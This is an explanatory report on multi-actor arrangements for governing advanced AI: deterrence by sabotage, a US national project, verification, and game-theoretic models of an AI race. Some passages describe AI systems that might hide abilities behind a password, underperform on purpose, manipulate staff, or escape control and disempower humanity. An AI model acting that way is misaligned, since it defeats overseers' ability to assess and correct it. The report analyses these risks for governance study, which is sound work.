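# Multi-actor arrangements for governing advanced AI: deterrence, shared projects, negotiated limits and balances of power

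## The options and what an arrangement has to achieve

Multi-actor arrangements for advanced AI govern the most capable AI systems while leaving power over them with several parties. The parties may be rival states, partners in a common project, or many AI systems that answer to different people. Writers on AI governance propose these arrangements as alternatives to three simpler options: let everyone build freely, stop building, or let one state or company develop advanced AI first and govern alone. Most exist only as proposals, and many borrow from nuclear history, particularly deterrence and the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority.

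The parties that matter most today are two states and a handful of companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal puts the US share of the world's AI chip cluster capacity at about 75 percent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. Private money dominates, with American firms and investors putting more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The leading laboratories also understand their systems better than any regulator does, so Segal counts them as powers in their own right.

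American politicians overstate how clear it is that the United States and China are racing each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States, but that it may feel compelled to try if the talk of a race takes hold.

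### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe it as a drop-in replacement for any human remote worker. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the term is too vague to base policy on. AI abilities develop unevenly (models in 2024 could solve hard physics problems but still miscount the letters in "strawberry"), so no clear point marks the arrival of AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments instead watch three abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology, and AI research without human help.

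Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In American government papers, however, the term may refer to any AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. (The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also uses the word to include the supporting software and infrastructure.) Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The two pose very different problems for governance because inspectors can count chips and satellites can photograph the buildings that house them, whereas weights are a file that nobody can recall after a theft or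 a public release.

An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which on paper equals the labour of a million researchers. They argue that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Research in which AI assists people does not count as a recursion, though Rendall and colleagues think the work of today's coding agents is arguably an early stage of one.

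A recursion is tempting because it could give one actor a strategic monopoly, an advantage large enough to dictate terms to all others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a lesser advantage, with which a state could subdue its adversaries in most matters but would still be vulnerable to their nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would upset the nuclear balance too. Single-actor control means only that one state or company holds the sole leading project and governs it alone, and that actor might be far ahead but still unable to dictate terms to anyone.

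### Three strategies and the case for a fourth

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the three wrote their paper. They start by rejecting three strategies.

The hands-off strategy puts no restrictions on developers, chips or models. Companies need not test whether their models could be used as weapons, chip makers may sell to anyone, and American firms go on publishing the weights of advanced models. Its supporters hold that AI favours defenders over attackers, so wide access does little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI favours attackers in the worst cases, because an engineered virus would spread faster than anyone could develop a cure, and the software that runs power grids and water plants often goes unpatched for years.

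*The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published in August 2026, defends wide distribution against this sort of worry. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the same ability would make every system more secure. His case seems weaker on biology. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and adjust if harmful examples emerge, but adjusting afterwards would help little if the first example were a pandemic. He departs from the pure hands-off position by supporting export controls on chips and by wanting laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can repair weak points before release.

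American policy is fairly close to this end of the range. On the day of the renaming order, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord. It commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, and leaves open whether any of this should later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

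A moratorium would halt development, either at once or when tests show a dangerous ability. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want the very abilities that are dangerous, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, since each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute the claim about motives. In their game-theoretic model, pausing serves a state's own interest once it thinks that losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the gains from winning. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, and that self-interest would not be enough if nobody could check compliance. The remaining objection, about verification, depends on the kind of moratorium, because Hendrycks and colleagues are criticizing a voluntary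 one and many supporters of a halt want one with enforcement.

Under the monopoly strategy, one project would secure control of advanced AI. The best-known version comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues, who think the real aim is superintelligence, reply that satellites would easily spot the facility, that an attack could destroy it, and that China would not wait for American dictates. Defenders see a lead as a source of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to spend more time making its systems safe.

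Hendrycks and colleagues classify a second proposal as a monopoly, an international consortium often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. It resembles a monopoly in that there would be a single leading project. But if rivals govern the consortium jointly, none of them has the power to dictate, so this report treats it as a multi-actor arrangement.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a Multipolar Strategy that combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, each power expects its rivals to disable any project it starts that aims at a strategic monopoly. Nonproliferation means that states keep advanced chips and weaponisable models away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness includes making AI chips at home and adopting AI in the armed forces. The paper presents this package as a middle degree of control, between open release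 to everybody and a single dominant power. The standoff is meant to be temporary, ideally ending in a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. The plan is vaguest about how rivals would get from threats to joint supervision, and offers little beyond the expectation that prosperity should make room for détente.

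### Four scenarios and their risks

Barnett and Scher divide the possibilities differently, into four courses that events might take. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

In Off Switch and Halt, states first build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere, and later use them for a global moratorium that could last decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and then imposes its terms on other countries. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little state intervention. (Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase differently, and the "light-touch legislation" they recommend means mandatory testing.) In Threat of Sabotage, great powers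 keep AI below some danger level by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, which Barnett and Scher liken to the deterrence described in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

They rate each scenario on four risks: loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity; misuse, in which malicious or careless people use AI to cause a catastrophe; war, in which great powers fight over AI; and bad lock-in, in which harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent.

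| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgment, given without probabilities. They openly favour a halt and call the other three courses reckless. In rating the halt well, they also seem to assume that states have already set it up; they list the difficulty of doing so separately, among its drawbacks.

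Much depends on premises that the authors list as points where readers may disagree. They assume that making a superintelligence pursue the goals its builders intend is a hard technical problem, and that one built soon would probably go wrong no matter who built it. A reader who thinks the problem is easier would lower the loss-of-control ratings for the National Project and Light-Touch, and would care much more about who wins.

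In the table, Threat of Sabotage does no worse than the US National Project on any of the four risks and does better on two, which is useful to know even for someone who rejects the halt. Compared with Light-Touch, it has a lower risk of misuse and loss of control but a higher risk of war.

### Four kinds of multi-actor arrangement

The proposals for sharing or dividing power over advanced AI fall into four families.

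- Under deterrence by sabotage, rival powers keep their own projects, and each expects the others to disable any project that aims at a strategic monopoly.
- In a shared project, several states or a wide body of shareholders own and govern one leading project together.
- Under negotiated limits, rival projects continue separately within bounds that the parties have agreed and can check.
- In a balance of power among AI systems, many systems that serve different people and pursue different goals check one another, so that none can rule the rest.

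Barnett and Scher's table covers the deterrence family directly but barely covers the other families. Their Off Switch needs much of the same monitoring as negotiated limits, and they mention a shared scientific project only as a possible step after a halt. Meta argues for a balance of power among AI systems. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about such a balance because they expect defensive technology to lag behind offensive technology.

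### The tests of stability and verification

An arrangement is stable if it passes three tests, the most familiar being whether any party would gain by defecting. Roussel and colleagues define a stable outcome as one in which no party can do better by changing its own course alone (a Nash equilibrium). They illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, even though one friend is mildly unhappy each time. In arms control, too, a stable outcome is not necessarily a good one, and the same two states may have two stable outcomes available, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

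The next question is whether any state gains by striking first. A state might keep every promise and still attack, because it expects its rival to pull ahead and thinks an attack will never be easier than it is now. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack over AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and both leading powers have nuclear weapons. They still think an attack is possible, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself quickly. No state has been in that position yet, so all the evidence comes from analogies.

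An arrangement also has to survive error and technical change. Error is likely because AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead. Technical change weakens fixed limits, even limits on compute, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the most robust indicator of what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run they will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years an unrevised ceiling would permit models that would once have needed eight times the permitted amount.

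Verification is the agreed means by which parties check that others keep their commitments. It raises its own questions about what someone must see, who must see it, and how soon.

The information the parties need depends on what was promised. Checking a limit on chips requires an inventory, while checking a ban on intelligence recursion requires knowing what the chips are doing, which is far more intrusive. The observers may be a rival's spies, a joint inspectorate, or perhaps an AI inspector that reports only whether a site complies. Espionage is not verification in the strict sense, because nobody has agreed to it, but deterrence can rely on it for a time. Barnett and Scher point out that projects would then need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states see in.

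Timing is the strictest of these requirements. Barnett and Scher argue that mutual sabotage holds only while states can both see and disrupt a project faster than its owner can turn it into a decisive advantage. Since disruption cannot begin before somebody has noticed, the two delays add up, and any arrangement that relies on a response has to satisfy

time to notice + time to respond < breakout time,

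where breakout is the move from permitted activity to a decisive advantage. An intelligence recursion would shrink the right-hand side. Inspectors who visit every three months miss, at worst, three months of progress at the ordinary pace, and thirty months' worth if research runs ten times faster. Good figures for breakout time are lacking. Barnett and Scher list among their open research questions how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre, or reach a given level of capability.

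## Control by a single actor as the standard of comparison

A single project can stop dangerous work more easily than a group of rivals could. If nobody else works at the frontier, the people who notice a danger and the people who can stop the work belong to one organisation, and they don't need a foreign government's agreement. Every multi-actor arrangement gives up some of that advantage, so a fair assessment compares it with single-actor control at its best. However, a project gains most of the advantages of single-actor control only after it has left its rivals behind, and most of the dangers arise before then.

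### The case for an American project

All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) voted for its *2024 Report to Congress*, submitted on 19 November 2024. The first of the report's ten key recommendations is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The Commission wants Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wants the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that lets defence orders be filled before others. It defines AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to a drop-in remote worker.

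It is unclear how centralised this would be. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with industry, as the Apollo programme did, and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. Several contractors might then each hold a set of weights. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a more extreme version, in which the government runs a single project itself. She thinks the Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel companies to accept defence contracts, might be enough. The government could buy up the necessary compute and so in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without nationalising any company. It is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the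 courts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a fuller argument for an American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, so he thought it mattered a great deal who built it first. The United States would use part of its lead for safety work. As Rendall and colleagues describe his plan, it would also negotiate from strength and oversee the building of an international safety regime, which makes the American monopoly, at least on paper, a step toward a wider arrangement.

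### What one project can do more easily

The most obvious gain from control by a single actor is security. Suppose five companies hold comparable weights, and each has a 10 percent chance in a given year of losing them to a spy. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is about 41 percent. A single project with the same security would face a 10 percent chance, and it could spend the whole security budget in one place.

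Security at frontier AI laboratories is currently poor. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for deeper government involvement, considers it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help.

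Government help also has drawbacks. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on the strategy paper he wrote with Schmidt and Wang, Hendrycks points out that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival nations, and that many others could not get a security clearance. He expects that securing a project against a superpower would take so much time and money that it would make the United States less competitive.

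A single project would also end the race among domestic firms. A company that pauses on its own loses ground to companies that carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government project could set one threshold for pausing and apply it to all frontier work.

A single leading project could also slow down without a treaty. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for almost six months and still finish first, provided it knows how far ahead it is. Barnett and Scher explain that it might not know, because a rival can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password, a model may underperform on purpose, and nobody has a general method for finding the upper limit of what a model can do. If estimates of the lead range from two months to ten, a cautious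 government may be willing to pause for only two. The lead also helps only with problems that can be solved before it runs out, and Barnett and Scher think that some safety problems could take years or decades.

Finally, a single actor needs no foreign inspectors and never has to argue with a rival about what counts as compliance. It can also keep its designs secret, whereas an inspection detailed enough to show what a data centre is doing may reveal how to do it.

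Even Barnett and Scher, who consider a national project far too dangerous, grant that centralisation has some benefits. A later halt would be easier to arrange because there would be fewer developers to coordinate, and the project's staff could switch to designing the technology to enforce it.

### What has to go right

Barnett and Scher base their version of the project on stories told by Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They list seven ways in which it could fail, roughly in the order in which they would arise. Turned round, these are seven conditions for success:

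1. The United States stays ahead of China.
2. Dangerous abilities do not spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project does not set off a war or a campaign of mutual sabotage.
4. There is enough compute, and automated research pays off well enough to keep progress going.
5. The AI systems pursue the goals that their builders intended.
6. The result is a decisive advantage, which may mean overcoming other states' nuclear deterrents.
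7. Nobody uses the AI to seize power, and the government is politically able to do what its plan requires.

Barnett and Scher attach no probabilities to these seven conditions. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, for example, all seven would hold a little less than half the time. But the conditions are not independent, since a longer lead helps with several of them, and some failures are much worse than others. A project that runs out of chips wastes money, while one that builds a misaligned superintelligence may get everybody killed.

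The sixth condition is the strangest, because many people outside the United States, and some inside it, would be relieved if it were not met. It also comes from the most ambitious version of the plan. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project would be safer if it aimed at a particular strategic ability, or at an economic lead from AI workers, instead of building a superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. That would keep the systems weaker and reduce the risk of losing control of them, but it would also give up part of what attracts supporters to a monopoly.

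### Provoking a rival

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the AI. The first is easy to overlook because American writers tend to imagine the race from the winner's side. At most one party can win, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

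Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the possible courses of an American superintelligence project as a tree. Rivals may disable the project early. If they do not, China may overtake it. If the United States stays ahead, it may lose control of the intelligence recursion, which at worst would lead to human extinction. If it keeps control, the recursion may still fail to produce superintelligence or any weapon that upsets the nuclear balance.

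In one path through the paper's tree, the United States outpaces China, nobody sabotages the project, and the recursion stays under control, but no superintelligence or superweapon results. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. On this view, a project can do harm even if it never works, because rivals respond to what it is trying to do. The paper presents extreme escalation as the typical outcome, which is a judgment about probability that the tree alone cannot establish.

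American nuclear weapons might deter rivals from striking, and a strike might not achieve much. One reader commented on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that attackers would have dozens of major data centre campuses to hit. This weakens the claim that sabotage would certainly stop the project, but a failed attack could still start a war.

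War could also start without a deliberate decision to prevent a monopoly. Rendall and colleagues worry that states losing ground may hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A secret cyberattack could leave a government confident in forces that an enemy has already compromised. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a clash. The biggest fear, that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. If he is right, a first strike would make little sense, though frightened leaders might not be sure of that in a crisis.

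How much alarm the project causes depends partly on its form. Barnett and Scher think private development with light government involvement would look more like business as usual to Beijing than a military project would. A government that wants a lead therefore has some reason to avoid calling its effort a Manhattan Project, even if it wants many of the same features.

### Haste and the safeguards against it

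Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest of the three dangers. A race shortens the time available for making AI safe and draws money and people away from that work. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. The size of the risk is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

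When Axios raised the danger of losing control, Kuiken replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", though he granted that there were risks to confront. This is a good answer to who should control AGI, but the interviewer had asked whether anyone could control it.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes safeguards in case it does. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. For emergencies, she suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

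Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The request would go to one person on duty, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, which would go through the same person because the data centre would have no outside network connection for a remote switch.

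The project would have checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before its first internal use, and whenever it gained new permissions. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would then vote, and work could continue only if a supermajority approved. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people who wanted to continue would not also be assessing the risk.

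It would probably be easier to impose these proposals on one project than on five competing companies. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A project that followed her rules might therefore have to pause for long periods while its rival continued. The rules would work best if the project had a comfortable lead. In a close race, the pressure to break them would be greatest just as the systems were becoming dangerous.

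She also wants leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race. While the main project continued, a government laboratory would develop ways to verify international limits on AI. Its staff could work outside the project's strictest security, perhaps with other countries. If the leaders decided that AGI was too dangerous to build, they could then offer a rival a way to verify limits along with a promise to stop. Barnett and Scher support such a change of course but note that the people in charge may have an incentive to resist it, since they might have to give up their own power.

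### Whether China is racing

The case for haste depends heavily on what China is doing. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Kuiken was more cautious, telling Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence services to report that China was further ahead than expected. Because his argument is about how to act under uncertainty, it would justify much the same policy whether or not China was racing.

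Most of the public evidence suggests that the United States and China are not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as finding that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has commercial reasons to want less regulation. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under some conditions.

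More recent testimony supports this reading. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Research for the Commission now also describes a different kind of competition from the one the Commission warned of in 2024. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that China uses open models throughout its factories and collects industrial data from them. An American AGI project would do little to stop China from building an advantage this way, which the paper warns could happen even if the United States successfully restricted China's training compute.

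None of this rules out a secret Chinese project or a change of policy, and Rendall and colleagues also point to a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But if the United States wrongly assumes that China is racing, it may start the race it fears. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may lose some of its lead, and how much depends on how soon it notices.

Those who favour a lead can answer that the United States need not rush to keep it, because it could also slow its rival down. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommends tracking technology for export-controlled chips, and renting out the most capable chips through the cloud instead of selling them. An American company can cut off a cloud customer more easily than it can recover a chip it has shipped. Such controls might preserve a lead with less pressure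 to compromise safety than a crash programme would create, though Beijing would see them as unfriendly.

### What binds the winner

Suppose the United States has a superintelligence that does what its operators want. The remaining danger is that the operators could use it to seize power. Anyone trying to seize a state has always needed soldiers, police and officials, and many attempts have failed because enough of them refused to help. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check, unless their builders had designed them to refuse as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call such a seizure of power an AI-enabled coup.

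This weakens one of the main arguments for the project. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly to prevent permanent totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. The worst case is lock-in, or permanent dictatorship, because a ruler with superintelligent surveillance and loyal machines might never face effective opposition.

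Barnett and Scher think that having several developers might make a power grab less likely, but that a determined group could still attempt one through methods such as extortion. They consider the net effect on the distribution of power unclear. They add that some centralisation may be crucial for governments to keep their monopoly on violence. A state too weak to control its AI companies could lose power to one of them.

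The safeguards for a centralised project do least to prevent abuse of power by the president. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. The president and the wider policy establishment would decide what to do with the finished system. She wants a plan for dealing with internal power grabs, but her study doesn't cover the concentration of power in general. The board could therefore stop the project from deploying a model that might escape, but Congress and the courts would have to stop a president who wanted to use a perfectly obedient one against political opponents, because the board would have no authority to do so.

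Foreign governments would have even less protection. The United States might promise to use its superintelligence only for defence, to share the economic gains, and to respect other states' sovereignty. Inspectors with enough access could examine the model, but they couldn't verify how a future government would use it. A specification that forbids aggression would provide limited assurance, because the owner could retrain the model after the inspectors leave. The secrecy that protects the weights from theft also makes it harder to show outsiders evidence about the model.

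Rivals would have to decide whether to trust the promise before the project succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer punish a breach and the winner could break its word whenever it wished. An honest American government would face this problem too, since it could not bind its successors. A rival that expects to be helpless later therefore has a reason to interfere now, even if it believes the present leaders mean well. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for an advantage that involves no violence, leaves adversaries their sovereignty and provokes no retaliation, but she admits this may be impossible.

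Rendall and colleagues find similar gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan for a safety regime under American leadership. He seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that the United States could either intimidate China into accepting the regime or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the United States would still want a safety regime after it had won. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration, whose declared aim is global AI dominance, would want one.

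A leading state could offer smaller assurances along the way. Barnett and Scher mention joint safety research, compute set aside for other countries, and voluntary commitments to share benefits. They call these soft commitments and think that hard ones, which the leader could not withdraw, are probably technically infeasible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments. This would reassure a rival deciding whether to tolerate an American project only if the means of binding the Americans existed before the project succeeded, and the rival trusted that they had not built in a way around it.

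## Testing whether rivals would keep to an arrangement

If states cannot bind themselves in advance, an arrangement lasts only as long as each of them does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Simple game theory gives analysts a quick way to check this. They list what each party gets from every combination of choices, then see whether any party would gain by changing its own choice. Nobody knows the real payoffs, so the method is better for showing which beliefs an arrangement depends on than for predicting what governments will do.

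### Three games

Three classic games can model two states that must each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The games differ only in how the states rank the outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something changes the payoffs.

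In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects his partner to leave does better to catch a rabbit alone. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, so the states' main problem is to convince each other that they will hold back.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. In an AI race with this structure, each state wants to race if the other will hold back, but would rather lose than have both race. In the stable outcomes, one state races and the other gives way, so the state that looks more reckless has an advantage.

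Writers disagree about which game describes AI rivalry, mostly because they start from different assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value relative capability over absolute safety, and arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states put survival first, and conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks chicken fits better, and suggests that the United States and China could switch to a stag hunt. To do that, they would have to change the payoffs or each other's beliefs about them.

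### A worked example

Let joint restraint pay each state 0. A state that races alone gains G with probability 1 − p. With probability p it loses control of its AI, which costs everyone C. A state whose rival wins safely loses D. If both race, control is lost with probability q, and otherwise each wins half the time. The expected payoffs are:

- racing alone: (1 − p)G − pC
- holding back against a racer: −(1 − p)D − pC
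- both racing: (1 − q)(G − D)/2 − qC

If G = D = 100 and C = 900, losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. With these illustrative values, small changes in the two risks are enough to produce all three games.

| p | q | Racing alone | Holding back against a racer | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | +50 | −140 | −90 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | 20% | −20 | −196 | −180 | Assurance game |
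| 5% | 20% | +50 | −140 | −180 | Chicken |

A state that trusts its rival to hold back will race only if racing alone has an expected value above 0, which requires p to be below G/(G + C), or 10 percent here. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same threshold and adds that it falls to 1 percent for anyone who thinks doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, so the post concludes that an agreement should be possible even by the estimates of people building the technology. One commenter replied that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning much more than the post assumes. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

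The loss from defeat, D, determines how much trust an assurance game needs, although it does not appear in the threshold. In the second row of the table, a state should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will do the same. If D doubles to 200, the required confidence rises to 76 percent. A state that does not want to cheat might therefore still refuse an agreement, because wrongly trusting its rival would be too damaging.

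In the first row of the table, if only one state races, it gets 50 and the other gets −140, a joint loss of 90. If both race, they lose 180 between them, and if both hold back, they lose nothing. On these numbers, control by a single state that races unopposed is better for the two states combined than a race between them, but worse than an agreement that holds.

### Does a second racer add danger?

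With p at 5 percent, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken once q passes about 16 percent, because joining the race is then worse for a state than losing it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in their RAND Corporation paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider the game of chicken unrealistic. In their model, one country speeding up exposes everyone to the full catastrophic harm, and a second adds nothing to it. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from speeding up alone exceeds that harm, and an assurance game if it does not. They acknowledge that the result would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. That is probably the normal case, because racing puts pressure on safety work.

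Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by comparing the payoffs of deploying AGI first and second. Both include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so the loss cancels out, and making the catastrophe worse would not slow the race. The same happens in the worked example if q equals p. A state that faces a racer then runs the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or not, and racing at least gives it a chance to avoid defeat.

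Tan's result assumes that the rival is racing. Tan points out that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas the cancellation applies once it is under way. If so, fear of catastrophe can support an agreement made early but may do little to restore one that has collapsed.

Tan also shows how good intentions can make matters worse. A state that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has an extra reason to develop advanced AI first, and both states can think this at once. The extra value such a state sees in being first is the cost of catastrophe, C, multiplied by the difference in risk. If C is 900 and a state puts its own risk at 12 percent and its rival's at 20 percent, that value is 72 points, nearly as much as G.

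### Adding a threat of sabotage

Now let the state that holds back try to sabotage the racer. The attempt succeeds with probability s, and success costs the racer K, in wrecked data centres for example, as well as ending its project. In the first row of the table, racing alone then pays

50(1 − s) − Ks.

If K is 20, racing stops being worthwhile once s exceeds 50/70, or about 71 percent. If K is 100, that threshold falls to 33 percent. If K is 0, racing is worthwhile at every s below 100 percent. Even a racer with a 99 percent chance of failure expects to gain half a point, because it loses nothing if it fails.

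Deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, therefore does not work in this model unless the attempt requires spending. Real projects do, even when nobody attacks them. If the racer must spend 20 upfront whatever happens, sabotage deters it once s exceeds 60 percent. Deterrence by punishment raises K further by threatening losses beyond the failure itself.

The other state must also be willing to attack. If it does nothing, it expects to lose 140 points, so an attack with a 71 percent chance of success is worth about 100 points to it. It would rationally hold off if it expected to lose more than that from retaliation. This calculation does not establish whether sabotage could succeed that often in practice.

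In the assurance game, a state already has nothing to gain by racing alone, but the ability to sabotage a rival can still make trust less risky. A state that could stop half of its rival's attempts to cheat would expect a payoff of −98 from holding back against a racer, instead of −196. That is better than the −180 it would get by joining the race, so holding back would make sense even if it doubted its rival.

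### When a moratorium serves self-interest

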